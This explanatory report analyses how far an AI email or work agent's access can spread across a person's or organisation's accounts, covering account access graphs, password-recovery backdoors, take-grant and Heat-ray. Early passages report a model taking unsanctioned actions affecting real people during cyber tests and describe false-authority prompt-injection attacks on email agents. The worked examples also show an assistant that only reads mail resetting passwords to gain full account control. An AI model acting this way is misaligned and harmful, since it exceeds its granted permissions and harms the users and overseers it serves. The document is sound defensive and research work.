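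A high success rate in a test shows what is likely to happen once a capable attacker tries. The risk to a particular user also depends on how often anyone tries, what the agent can reach and whether someone notices in time. Real cases may be scarce partly because attackers have had easier options. One break-in at Drift exposed data from hundreds of organisations, while an email to an agent compromises one mailbox. That gives users limited comfort, since an attacker can send the same email to many people.

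Some incidents may also go unnoticed, because an agent's unwanted actions use the same token as its ordinary ones. Anthropic keeps transcripts of its models' work but didn't discover the July police tip until 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's first search for break-ins that occurred during cybersecurity tests covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Most people who use an email agent have no comparable record to search.

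There is little evidence on how often agents use access nobody meant to give them, and what exists varies greatly with the setting. After its first search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Those runs involved a hacking exercise with safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately turned on. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to act similarly. Neither result can be used to estimate how often an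 assistant that sorts someone's mail would use unintended access.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a reason to worry despite today's low numbers. They argue that developers are defending against a kind of attack that will become less important. As models learn to ignore obvious instructions in their data, attackers will instead make false claims about the situation that make a harmful action seem appropriate. In their tests, two widely used prompt-injection detectors did little better than chance, or worse, at distinguishing emails that claimed false authority from those that did not. An automated attacker that kept adjusting such claims succeeded against an email assistant 96.7% of the time, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

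They also argue informally that no fixed rule can solve the problem. Suppose an email asks an agent to process a refund and says that the department head has approved it. If the agent accepts such statements, an attacker can make one up. If it ignores them, it will also ignore genuine approvals and fail at its job. True and false statements can be worded identically, so an agent with only the text will make one mistake or the other. More context might help it check, but an attacker may be able to influence that context too.

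The argument is sound if the agent has no independent way to check the claim, but often it has one. For example, a program could look up the refund in the department's approval system. Wu and colleagues built a prototype that compared claims about a mailbox with the mail provider's records and checked whether the action suited the user's request. None of the 480 attacks succeeded against it, although the researchers had designed it to stop that particular attack.

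The argument also doesn't account for how often an agent would have to refuse legitimate requests, or how much those refusals would matter. They would matter a lot for many tasks, since an assistant that ignored every request in its user's mail would be of little use. They would usually matter little for account recovery, because people seldom need to reset a password and can open the link themselves when they do. An email agent could therefore leave all reset messages alone without becoming much less useful.

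## Computing reach across a person's accounts

How far an email assistant can get depends on which accounts accept a message as proof of ownership, and on what those accounts give access to. Most people have too many accounts to work this out in their heads. *User account access graphs* (2019), by Sven Hammann and three colleagues, presents a way to calculate it, and was the first formal method to cover a person's whole setup. The method includes physical access, since someone who can open a letterbox may find credentials that a company sent by post.

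### Accounts as a graph

An account access graph is a diagram in which each point, called a vertex, stands for an account, a device or a credential. Arrows, called edges, show how one gives access to another. For example, an arrow from a password to a mailbox means that the password helps someone get into the mailbox.

Each arrow also has a colour. If several arrows of one colour lead into a vertex, someone needs everything those arrows come from. Arrows of different colours are alternatives, so satisfying one colour is enough. In symbols, a graph is

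G = (V, E, C), with E ⊆ V × V × C

where V is the set of vertices, C is the set of colours, and E is the set of arrows. Each arrow is a triple (u, v, c) that leads from u to v in colour c.

Cooper (2024), in *PyTac*, a student project on software for these graphs, gives the example of a phone that opens with either a password or a fingerprint. Red arrows might run from "locked phone" and "password" to "unlocked phone", and blue arrows from "locked phone" and "fingerprint" to the same vertex. Colours have meaning only at the vertex where the arrows end, so a red arrow into the phone is unrelated to a red arrow into a bank account. Cooper also points out that adding a method that requires the locked phone, the password and the fingerprint would add little security, because the two existing methods would still work.

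Each colour is equivalent to a recovery method in Li and colleagues' notation, where a person must supply every item in at least one method. The graph also includes the connections between services, through which access to one account can help someone enter another.

One account may need several vertices. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) uses separate vertices for a mail account and an open session of that account. A graph for an AI agent would need another vertex for a token that can only read mail, with fewer arrows leading out of it.

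### Computing the closure

The closure of a starting set is everything that someone can reach from it. It takes four steps to compute:

1. Put everything the agent has at the start into a set, H.
2. For each vertex outside H, check the arrows leading into it, one colour at a time. If H contains everything that the arrows of one colour come from, the agent can reach that vertex.
3. Add all such vertices to H.
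4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

If P(v, c) stands for the vertices with an arrow of colour c into v, each round computes

Hₙ₊₁ = Hₙ ∪ {v : P(v, c) ⊆ Hₙ for some colour c that leads into v}

Walker (2023), in *Graph-Driven Security*, sets out a later version of the model in which two rules together do the same thing. One determines whether a participant "could access" a vertex, given what they already have, and the other adds the vertex to what they have.

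The calculation always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one vertex and the graph has a finite number of them. The order in which vertices are added doesn't affect the result, since gaining access to one thing never removes access to another. In some richer models, where programs can keep creating new objects and rights, the calculation may never end.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana has accounts with a shop, a bank and a photo site. The shop resets her password for anyone who enters an emailed code. The bank asks for an emailed code and a texted code together. The photo site accepts only single sign-on from her mail provider, and it makes the provider ask for her credentials each time, so a logged-in session is not enough. Her graph has six vertices, and these are the arrows between them:

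| To reach | Someone needs |
|---|---|
| Shop | Mail reading |
| Bank | Mail reading and phone codes |
| Photo site | Full control of the mail account |
| Mail reading | Full control of the mail account |

Her assistant can read mail and open web pages. It therefore starts with H = {mail reading}. The first round adds the shop but not the bank, because the assistant has no phone codes. The second round adds nothing, since no arrows lead out of the shop, and the calculation stops. Other starting sets give different results:

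| What the assistant has at the start | Accounts it can reach |
|---|---|
| Mail reading | Shop |
| Phone codes | None |
| Mail reading and phone codes | Shop and bank |
| Full control of the mail account | Shop and photo site |
| Full control of the mail account, and phone codes | Shop, bank and photo site |

Someone who reviewed the two permissions separately would find that mail reading reaches a shop and that phone codes reach nothing. They might then conclude that an assistant with both could reach only the shop, and they would miss the bank. If cl(A) is the closure of a set A, then

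cl(A) ∪ cl(B) ⊆ cl(A ∪ B)

and the right-hand side can be larger. Permissions must therefore be assessed together. Access to text messages gives nothing to an assistant without mail access, but it gives the bank account to one that already reads mail. Approval systems seldom work this way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that decisions to approve an agent's request rarely take into account what the agent already holds.

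Ana could let one assistant read her mail and another read her texts, and neither could reach the bank alone. But if one assistant could ask the other for a code, their permissions would combine. If the same company ran both assistants and kept both tokens on its servers, a thief who broke into those servers could also combine the permissions.

Now suppose Ana adds her phone number to her mail account in case she forgets the password. The provider will then give control of the account to anyone with a code texted to that number. This adds one arrow to the graph, from phone codes to full control of the mail account. An assistant that starts with only phone codes now gains control of the mail account in the first round, mail reading and the photo site in the second, and the shop and the bank in the third.

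Ana has not changed what the assistant may do, but its permission now reaches all of her accounts, when previously it reached none. The bank still requires two codes, but anyone who can read her texts can get both.

### Backdoors in the graph

In this model, a backdoor is a weakness that account recovery creates, whether or not anyone intended it. An account has a backdoor for a given attacker if the attacker can get in using at least one recovery method but not through ordinary logins alone. The recovery method may belong to that account or to a connected one.

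Hammann, Crabb and colleagues illustrate this with a phone, its text messages and a mail account. The owner logs in to the mail account with a password and can recover the account with a texted code. Unlocking the phone requires having it and either a fingerprint or a PIN, but the lock screen shows incoming texts in full.

An attacker who takes over the phone number through a SIM swap receives the code and recovers the mail account without its password. A thief who steals the locked phone does the same by reading the code on its screen. The mail account therefore has a backdoor for both attackers. Hiding messages on the lock screen would block the thief's route in this graph, but not the SIM swap.

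The researchers' software looked for backdoors open to four kinds of attacker. One can obtain text messages without the phone, and another can steal devices but knows no secrets. A third can obtain passwords, and a fourth can obtain weak secrets such as security answers and unlock patterns. If an account used for single sign-on has a backdoor, so do the accounts it opens.

The search for text-message backdoors would also find the accounts that an assistant with access to its user's texts could recover. None of the four attackers matches an assistant that can read mail but knows no passwords. An analyst could easily add such an attacker, and it would have a backdoor into most of the sites that Li and colleagues tested.

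### The graphs of 20 people

Hammann, Crabb and colleagues interviewed 20 people in February and March 2020 and drew a graph for each. The interviewer asked participants about their devices, passwords, email accounts and ways of recovering access, and had them look up settings they were unsure about. The software then searched each graph for backdoors, and the interviewer discussed the results with the participant.

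The graphs had between 30 and 59 vertices. The true numbers were probably higher, because the interviewer didn't try to list every account. In 11 of the 20 graphs, all the vertices were connected in a single network. Even in those graphs, a vertex did not necessarily give access to all the others, because each arrow works in only one direction and some accounts require several things at once to access.

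The researchers used access sets to find the most important vertices. An access set for an account is a group of vertices that is enough to reach it, but would not be if any member were removed. For each access set it belongs to, anywhere in the graph, a vertex earns 1 point if it is the only member, half a point if there are two members, a third if there are three, and so on. Every vertex scores at least 1 because it is an access set for itself.

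In Ana's original graph, phone codes score 2: 1 point for the codes themselves and half a point for each of two ways into the bank, one combining them with mail reading and the other with full control of the mail account. Full control of the mail account scores highest, at 4.5. Once Ana adds her phone number for recovery, phone codes alone can open everything else in the graph, so their score rises to 6, the highest.

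A device was the most central vertex for 14 of the 20 participants, and for eight of them it was the phone. Devices scored highly because they held saved passwords or had open sessions with important accounts. One participant's most central vertex was a fingerprint, which unlocked their phone, tablet and laptop. Another's was the password to an online file containing their other passwords.

These results suggest that an agent working on someone's computer may have more reach than an agent connected to any one of their accounts. The comparison did not separate locked from unlocked devices, though, and an agent may have access to only part of a device.

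All but two participants used text messages as a second factor or for recovery on at least one account, and eight had a phone that displayed messages on its lock screen. The software found backdoors for attackers who could obtain texts or steal a device, but none for attackers who knew only weak secrets, because the sites that used security questions often required something else as well.

Participants tended to underestimate the importance of their central accounts. One said that they didn't want anyone in their email but that it contained nothing they were afraid of someone reading. Judging a permission to read mail by what the mail contains is sensible, but it leaves out every account that someone could reset through that mail. Another participant said, after seeing their graph, that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone".

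The sample was small, the average age was 25.5, and the researchers assume many participants were students. The participants had volunteered for a study of security risks, so they were probably more interested in security than most people. The study is good evidence that ordinary setups can be this entangled, but it can't show how common any particular weakness is.

### How a loop turns reading into control

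Seven participants had a graph with at least one cycle, a loop of arrows that leads back to its starting point. Two of the seven had two cycles, making nine in total. In five of the nine, each vertex alone was enough to open the next, so anyone with access to one could reach them all. In three of these five cycles, two email accounts were recovery addresses for each other. In the other two, a password manager held the password for an online storage service, which gave access to the password manager.

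Loops are particularly important when an assistant has limited permissions. Suppose Ben's work and personal mailboxes are each other's recovery addresses, and both providers require only an emailed code to reset a password. An assistant that can only read his work mail could reset the password of his personal mailbox and gain full control of it. It could then use the personal mailbox to reset the password of the work mailbox, which it could originally only read.

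The token's scope would still prohibit changes to the work account, but the assistant would make them by logging in as Ben with a new password. A second factor on either mailbox would normally break the loop, as long as nobody could remove it by email.

Loops also make it harder for the owner to recover accounts. If an intruder controls both of Ben's mailboxes, Ben can't use either one to recover the other. He would need something outside the loop, such as a printed recovery code.

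### Scores for security and lockout

The closure shows whether an agent can reach an account, but not how hard it would be for other people to get into that account. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2024) rates both this difficulty and the owner's risk of losing access. Its graphs use symbols for "and" and "or" instead of colours.

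In one scoring scheme, each way of logging in is rated low, medium or high. Passwords and PINs are low, codes from a text or an app are medium, and physical security keys and smart cards are high. If a login requires several methods, it gets the highest of their ratings, because an intruder has to get past the hardest one. If any one of several methods is enough, the account gets the lowest of their ratings, because an intruder can choose the easiest.

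For example, an account that requires a password and a security key has a high rating. If the owner adds a recovery email address with a low rating, the account's rating becomes

min(max(low, high), low) = low

The security key no longer improves the rating, because an intruder can go around it.

This summary is useful for comparing accounts, but it leaves out information that matters for an AI agent. A method's rating describes how hard it is for intruders in general to get past, but an assistant may already have what the method requires. A texted code is rated medium, yet it is no obstacle to an assistant that reads its user's texts. The closure accounts for this because it starts with what the agent already has.

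The lockout score estimates how many things an owner would have to lose before losing the account. Büttner and Gruschka work through an account whose owner can get in with a memorised password together with either a tablet or a phone. The owner can also recover it with the phone alone. Written with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the ways in are

(memory ∧ (tablet ∨ phone)) ∨ phone

Multiplying this out gives three combinations:

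(memory ∧ tablet) ∨ (memory ∧ phone) ∨ phone

The middle one is redundant, since the phone is enough without the password. That leaves

(memory ∧ tablet) ∨ phone

Each item now gets a value of 1 divided by the number of combinations in which it appears. Memory, tablet and phone each appear once, so each has a value of 1. The score takes the smallest value within each combination and adds up the results:

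min(1, 1) + 1 = 2

The owner can therefore lose any one of the three and still get in. Losing the phone and the tablet would lock them out, and so would losing the phone and forgetting the password.

The score is a lower bound on the true number of losses. Suppose the owner could open an account with any two of three devices. Each device would appear in two combinations and have a value of one half, so the score would be 1.5, but the owner would have to lose two devices to be locked out.

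Improving one measure can worsen the other. Adding a recovery email address can raise the lockout score, because it gives the owner another way in, but it lowers the security rating. An owner who removed every recovery method to limit an assistant's reach might lose access to the account if their phone broke.

### Google and Apple accounts in a larger survey

In January 2023, Büttner and Gruschka surveyed 185 people about their settings, 94 with Google accounts and 91 with Apple accounts. About half lived in the United States and half in Germany. They wrote software that turned each person's answers into a graph, so they could study far more people than interviews would allow.

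Of the Google users, 68% had turned on at least one second factor, roughly ten times the 2015 estimate that Li and colleagues cited. The researchers had expected an increase because Google began enrolling users automatically in 2021. Only two of the 94 used a security key, while 76 had a recovery email address and 64 had a recovery phone.

No Google account earned a high security rating, and most had a low one. Most Apple accounts had a medium rating, and two had a high one. The difference arises partly because Apple automatically treats a user's logged-in devices as second factors. It also arises because the researchers did not know how well people protected their recovery mailboxes, so they assumed a low rating for all of them. Some of those mailboxes may have been better protected than the Google accounts they could recover.

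The results therefore show how much depended on another mailbox, not that most of the Google accounts were easy to enter. The survey did not cover that mailbox, but a full graph of each person's accounts would have included it.

The lockout results depend less on that assumption. Ten Google accounts and 17 Apple accounts scored 1, meaning that losing a single thing could lock the owner out. That thing was the main phone for all ten Google users and 16 of the 17 Apple users.

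The score does not establish that access to the phone would also be enough to enter these accounts, although Büttner and Gruschka infer that it would. One of the ten Google accounts required both a phone and a memorised password, so losing either would lock the owner out, but an intruder would need both. To learn whether an agent on the phone could enter an account, an analyst would have to compute the closure from what the agent can use there.

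### When access changes over time

A closure describes one arrangement of accounts, but anyone who gets into an account may then change that arrangement. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to follow such changes. Its graphs also record who (such as the user or an adversary) currently has access to each vertex.

Eight operations change the graph. Three change only who has access. A participant can gain access by following the arrows, discover it in some way the graph doesn't explain, or lose it. The other five create or delete accounts and add or remove ways into them. A participant must already have access to an account before adding a new way into it.

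A tactic is a short program made of these operations. It can run steps in order, check a condition, or try an alternative if a step fails. Researchers can use tactics to describe an attack or the steps an owner takes to recover from one.

The extension matters even in a simple case. Suppose Ana approves a mail assistant, it resets her shop password, and she then revokes its token. In the model, the assistant gains mail reading, follows an arrow to the shop, and then loses mail reading. It can still reach the shop, because losing a vertex does not undo the access gained through it. Someone who later computed the closure from the assistant's current tokens would start with an empty set and wrongly conclude that the assistant could reach nothing.

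Arnaboldi and colleagues applied the method to attacks on phones that journalists publicised in 2023. Walker explains that a thief with an iPhone and its PIN could take over the owner's whole Apple account. According to the University of Birmingham's *Researchers unveil new way to counter mobile phone ‘account takeover’ attacks*, the simulations showed that the strategy used to get into Apple Pay would not work against Android's equivalent service, because of protections on the Google account. The researchers suggested that Apple ask for a previous password as well as the PIN, and the university says Apple has since added a fix.

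Here the graph helped identify the missing requirement. But the attacks were already public, so the case is better evidence that the model can help explain a known weakness than that it can help find new ones.

Walker and Cooper both built software to run tactics. Walker's program checks every condition against the original graph and updates the graph only at the end, so it can't test whether one step makes a later step possible. Cooper's program updates the graph as it goes and can return to an earlier state when an attempt fails. Cooper used it to model how an attacker could exploit loops in a user's accounts.

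### Building the graph from a person's own data

An hour-long interview is too slow for most people, and a graph soon goes out of date. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs* (2021), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, proposed building the graph from data that users already have. It used their email archives and the copies of personal data that companies must provide under privacy law, and connected the results to existing analysis tools.

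An email archive is a good place to find forgotten accounts, because many services send a welcome message. It is less likely to show how each service handles account recovery, since a user who has never forgotten a password may have no reset messages. Someone still has to check whether each service would accept an emailed code alone.

*Multi-Account Dashboard for Authentication Dependency Analysis* (2022) proposed a standard description of a service's login and recovery methods that could supply this information. It also introduced an add-on for KeePass, a password manager, that looks for weak links between a user's accounts and suggests improvements. Large providers offer their own security checks, but Hammann, Crabb and colleagues point out that these consider only the accounts connected to that provider. A check at Ana's mail provider might report that her account is well protected without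 mentioning the shop.

A finished graph would itself be sensitive, because it would list a person's accounts and the easiest ways into them. An assistant that could read the user's mail could also read much of the archive that software might use to build such a graph.

### What the graphs leave out

Errors in a graph can make an agent's reach look larger or smaller than it is. Leaving out risk checks makes it look larger, because a check might keep the agent out of an account that the closure includes. Büttner and Gruschka could not include these checks because their graphs stay the same from one login to the next. Overestimating reach is fairly safe, and risk checks were rare on the sites that Li and colleagues tested.

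Missing arrows are more dangerous because they leave out accounts that an agent can reach. People forget old accounts, recovery addresses and keys in old messages. They may not know that a service they use through single sign-on also accepts password resets by email.

Support desks are another gap. Büttner and Gruschka left out Apple's recovery through customer service because it is hard to model. An analyst could draw an arrow from "facts found in old mail" to an account, but whether that route works may depend on which employee answers. The Instagram incident was even harder to anticipate, because a graph based on Instagram's intended rules would have shown access to the registered mailbox as a requirement, which the bug removed.

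In terms of Miller's bounds, a closure is certain to contain everything an agent could bring about only if the graph includes every route. Graphs based on interviews and published rules probably miss some routes, so they are more reliable for showing that a route exists than for proving that none does. Ana can check an arrow from mail reading to the shop by reading the shop's recovery page, but an arrow to her pension account may be missing because she forgot to mention a recovery address.

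### Applying the model to AI agents

Nobody appears to have published an account access graph for an AI agent, although the model would need few changes. In the version by Arnaboldi and colleagues, the agent could be another participant alongside the user and the adversary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* distinguishes between agents that act with authority delegated by their user and agents that have their own identity. An agent acting for Ana would start with the vertices she had shared. An agent with its own mailbox would start with that mailbox, and the analyst would have to look for services that accept its address.

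The graph would also need vertices for an agent's abilities. For an agent without an internet connection, like the one in *Agentic Email*, an analyst could add a vertex for opening web pages and require both it and mail reading. Granting the agent web access would then enlarge the closure, even though web access is not a permission on any account.

Outsiders who can influence the agent are harder to include. An arrow from "can send Ana email" to "mail reading" would represent a prompt injection that makes her assistant disclose messages. Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that such injections are realistic for many email agents, but they work only some of the time, and the original model has no probabilities. For a cautious estimate, an analyst could assume they always work.

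The closest existing work concerns organisations, which the model can also represent, according to *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025). *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (SpecterOps, 2026) describes a commercial product that uses a different kind of graph to trace which resources can be reached through a company's AI agents. SpecterOps argues that an ordinary review can list an agent's connections and permissions but generally can't follow them across several systems, where the agent may act under a different identity at each step.

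## Computing reach across an organisation's systems

A large company may have hundreds of thousands of accounts and machines, and every day its administrators change who can use them. An account access graph shows who has access at one moment, but the company also needs to know how access could change as users and programs pass rights to one another. Computer scientists began studying this problem in the 1970s, when many people often shared a single computer.

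### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, formalised the question of whether a given user or program can ever obtain a given right, which they called the safety question. They described a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object that a subject might use. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object, such as reading or owning it. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

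A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not already contain it. Many leaks, such as sharing a file, are harmless. But a right given to a colleague could later pass to people the owner never meant to have it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning no single procedure can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject for the next square. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol on its square, and an extra right marks the machine's position and current state. The commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape, and create a new subject whenever the machine needs another square.

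The table leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can predict this for every machine, so no procedure can predict every leak. The limit arises because a flexible enough set of rules for passing on rights works like a programming language. Someone could run the commands and watch for a leak, but if none appeared, they might never know whether one was still to come.

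Despite this result, it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. If no command can create anything, the table has only finitely many possible states, and a program could check them all, though this might take impractically long. Harrison and colleagues also found a procedure for deciding whether a system is safe when each of its commands makes only one change. They considered such systems unrealistic, because a single command could not both create a file and record its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this restricted case is to compute.

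Safety is decidable in some systems where owners choose who may use their files. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, give a procedure for deciding safety in one of the oldest such schemes, with a running time that grows with the cube of the size of the input. Some later researchers had wrongly concluded from the general result that safety is undecidable in all such systems, a belief Li and Tripunitara describe as a myth.

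Harrison and colleagues had suggested deleting trusted subjects from the table before the analysis, but other subjects may still use a trusted subject as an intermediary. Li and Tripunitara corrected this by keeping trusted subjects in the table and assuming only that those subjects start no changes themselves. A company that left its mail assistant out of an analysis because it trusted the assistant's maker would miss every route that passes through the assistant.

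Shi, Du and colleagues prove a similar theorem for AI agents in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions. An agent could run any computation and do something forbidden only if the computation finishes, so predicting whether the agent will do something forbidden would require predicting whether the computation will finish. An analyst can compute reach without this prediction by assuming that the agent will use every permission it has, as Miller's most cautious bound does.

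### The take-grant model

The take-grant model keeps the safety question but allows only a few ways to change rights. Snyder (1980) explains in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that researchers developed it in response to the undecidability result. The model represents a system as a graph in which arrows show who has which rights to what. Besides ordinary rights such as reading, it has two special rights, take and grant. A subject with the take right to something can acquire any right that thing holds, and a subject with the grant right to something can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects, and give up rights.

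Suppose a company's onboarding program has the grant right to its payroll program, and the payroll program can read a salary file. The onboarding program has no take right to the payroll program, so it seems unable to get anything from it. But the following four steps, adapted from a derivation by Snyder, give it the right to read the salary file:

1. The onboarding program creates a folder, with take and grant rights to it.
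2. It grants the payroll program the grant right to the folder.
3. The payroll program grants the folder the right to read the salary file.
4. The onboarding program takes that right from the folder.

Here the folder holds a right, much as a document can contain a key. The third step requires the payroll program to cooperate, which is an assumption of the model.

If subjects cooperate, rights can pass along a take or grant arrow in either direction. Subjects joined directly by such arrows can therefore all acquire any right that one of them has. Creating new subjects doesn't extend this sharing to anyone else, because a new subject connects to the rest of the graph only through its creator. A program can thus answer the question by looking for certain kinds of path in the original graph, without trying sequences of steps. The search takes linear time, so a graph twice as large takes about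 twice as long.

Snyder also worked out when a subject can steal a right, which in the model means acquiring it without any of its original holders granting it to anyone. A related calculation gives the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach someone, which is two in the payroll example.

### Formal rights and practical access

People can learn what a file contains without ever having the right to read it. In *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, Bishop and Snyder (1979) call acquisition *de jure* when a user gets information by exercising a right that the system recognises. They call it *de facto* when the user gets the information in practice, usually with someone's help, and may never be able to obtain the right.

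In their example, Charlie can read a file that Baker cannot, and both can use a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox at Baker's request, and Baker reads the copy. Baker won't see later changes to the file and has to trust that the copy is complete and accurate, but otherwise has the same information as Charlie. A third user, Abel, can take rights from Baker. If Abel takes the right to read the mailbox, he can also read the copy, even if Charlie meant it only for Baker.

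Bishop and Snyder added rules for such flows of information to the take-grant model. They found arrangements in which someone could learn what a file contains only by combining formal transfers of rights with practical transfers of information. A program can also check for these combinations in linear time. Their analysis assumes that everyone cooperates, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. They suggest that the number of people who must cooperate could help show how likely a transfer is, because a large group is harder to enlist. That reasoning is weaker if the collaborators are copies of one AI agent, since a message that persuades one copy may persuade them all.

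The same method works in reverse, to find who can get information into a given file or program. This would help a company with AI agents identify the outsiders whose text could reach an agent, since an attacker needs that access for prompt injection.

Passwords and keys are information that also grants rights. In *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, Bishop describes a capability, which gives whoever holds it access to something, as "permissions encoded as information". A copy gives the same access as the original, so systems normally keep capabilities where ordinary programs cannot read them. An API key works in much the same way, but people paste keys into support tickets and emails.

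The combined model would underestimate the effect of those keys. Its rules for formal rights don't cover practical flows of information, so a user who reads a copy of a key gains no new right in the model. An analyst could correct this by treating the right to read a document that contains a working key as a take right. The hosting company's AI tool in the earlier example would then have a take right to Ben's support ticket and could acquire the right to change his website. This correction is hard to apply in practice because the analyst has to know which documents contain keys.

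### Heat-ray and chains of logins

On a company network, a computer can usually act for whoever is logged in to it. An intruder who controls one machine may therefore be able to use the account of an administrator logged in there to control other machines, where more people are logged in. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) called this an identity snowball attack in *Heat-ray* and measured how far one could spread in an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines.

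The arrows in their graph led from each machine to the accounts logged in to it, from each account to the groups it belonged to, and from accounts and groups to the machines they administered. The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007 and included 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million arrows.

The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that someone had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could have taken control of more than 1,000 others. This calculation assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that nobody would repeat a login and that each person's access disappeared from the machine immediately after login. Even then, an intruder starting from a typical machine could have reached more than 700 others within a day.

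The Heat-ray software recommends connections to remove from the graph. It looks for small sets of connections whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. An administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the software uses these decisions to predict which other changes would keep people from doing their jobs.

In the first round, 78 approved changes reduced the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. Some removed administrator rights from groups with thousands of members, and others changed automated scripts that logged in to many machines with powerful accounts. After ten rounds, which took less than three hours in total, 41 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines were dangerous starting points, a reduction of 96%. The remaining ones may be hard to eliminate, because administrators with powerful accounts have to log in to some machines.

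Simpler rules were much less effective. The researchers tried removing administrator rights from the groups with the largest combination of members and machines. This affected 167 groups, slightly more than Heat-ray had changed, but left more than 500 dangerous starting points. Allowing each powerful account to log in to only one machine left more than 770, and both rules together left more than 240. These results are good evidence for analysing the whole graph, because the simpler rules were based on the size of each individual group or account.

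The 96% figure is the reduction in how much an intruder could reach in the edited graph, not a fall in actual break-ins. It comes from one organisation and depends on the researchers' guidelines for which changes would be practical.

### BloodHound and cloud policy analysis

Later tools apply the same idea to other data. The table compares Heat-ray with two widely used ones.

| Tool | Input | Question | Output | Blind spots |
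|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-ray | Logins, group memberships and administrator rights | Which connections let an intruder spread most widely? | A ranked list of changes | Software flaws, stored keys and other kinds of access |
| BloodHound | Company directories, administrator rights and current logins | Which accounts have a route to the most powerful ones? | A map of the routes | Changes since the last collection, and systems outside the data |
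| IAM Access Analyzer | Access policies in Amazon's cloud | Which resources do the policies open to outsiders? | A finding for each such resource | Keys inside the resources, and what happens to copied data |

BloodHound maps Active Directory, the Microsoft software many companies use to manage their employees' accounts, groups and computers. It also maps Entra, the cloud counterpart. Security testers released BloodHound in 2016 to find routes through their clients' networks. Defenders now use it to find and close those routes, but intruders can use it too. Its map goes out of date quickly. If an administrator logs in to an ordinary laptop an hour after BloodHound collects its data, any route this opens won't appear until the next collection.

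SpecterOps (2025), which develops BloodHound, argues that alerts around important systems are not enough, because intruders can avoid them by buying stolen credentials or stealing login tokens. It adds that accounts belonging to programs now outnumber those belonging to people. SpecterOps sells a product for this problem, but the break-ins at Drift and Vercel support its point about tokens.

IAM Access Analyzer, which Amazon Web Services introduced in 2019, solves a narrower problem more thoroughly. A company specifies which accounts it trusts. The tool then translates the policies on the company's storage, encryption keys and other resources into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether those policies would allow any request from outside the trusted accounts. This covers every possible request under those policies, including ones a human reviewer might never think to test. The tool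 avoids the undecidability problem because it analyses only the current policies, not what a long series of changes could turn them into.

Each finding about outside access covers one resource. If a policy lets a supplier use an administrative role inside the company, the finding identifies the role, but someone still has to work out what the role can reach.

### Two definitions of blast radius

Security teams with thousands of accounts often want a score that shows which ones to examine first. Many call this score an account's blast radius, but they calculate it in different ways.

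Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, base their score on the set of services that an intruder could reach with a stolen credential. Each service, v, has a weight, w(v), for how serious its loss would be. If R is the set of services within reach, then

blast radius = Σ w(v), summed over every v in R

If every service has a weight of 1, the score is the number of services. To compare designs for a whole system, the researchers multiply each possible break-in's score by its estimated probability and add up the results. Someone has to supply the probabilities and weights, so a precise score may rest on rough guesses.

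Taipale and Lainio also account for services that accept credentials from a shared issuer, as with single sign-on. An intruder who controls the issuer can enter all of these services, even if the company has put them in separate security zones.

*Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) measures how far apart an account's permissions are in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure arranges resources in a hierarchy. The tenant, which represents the whole organisation, is at the top, with management groups below it and subscriptions below those. Companies often use management groups to separate countries or departments, or to keep live systems apart from test systems.

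For two permissions to read or write data, let d be the depth of the lowest level that contains both, counting the tenant as 0. The distance between them is

distance = k / 2^(2d + 1)

where k is 1 for reading or writing alone and 2 for both. (If the permissions are at different levels, k depends on what the account can do at the higher one.) An account's blast radius is the largest distance between any two of its permissions. An account with only one permission gets the score for that permission's own level.

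Suppose a company has 100 databases of equal importance, spread over two management groups, one for live systems and one for testing. Each subscription sits directly below one of these groups, at depth 2. Three programs can read data but not change it:

| Program | What it can read | Databases reached | Azure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 40 databases in one live subscription | 40 | 1/32 |
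| Reporting | One live database and one test database | 2 | 1/2 |
| Audit | Everything, through one permission on the tenant | 100 | 1/2 |

The backup program's blast radius is 20 times as large as the reporting program's when measured by the number of databases. The Azure metric instead makes the reporting program's blast radius 16 times as large, because only the tenant contains both of the reporting program's databases.

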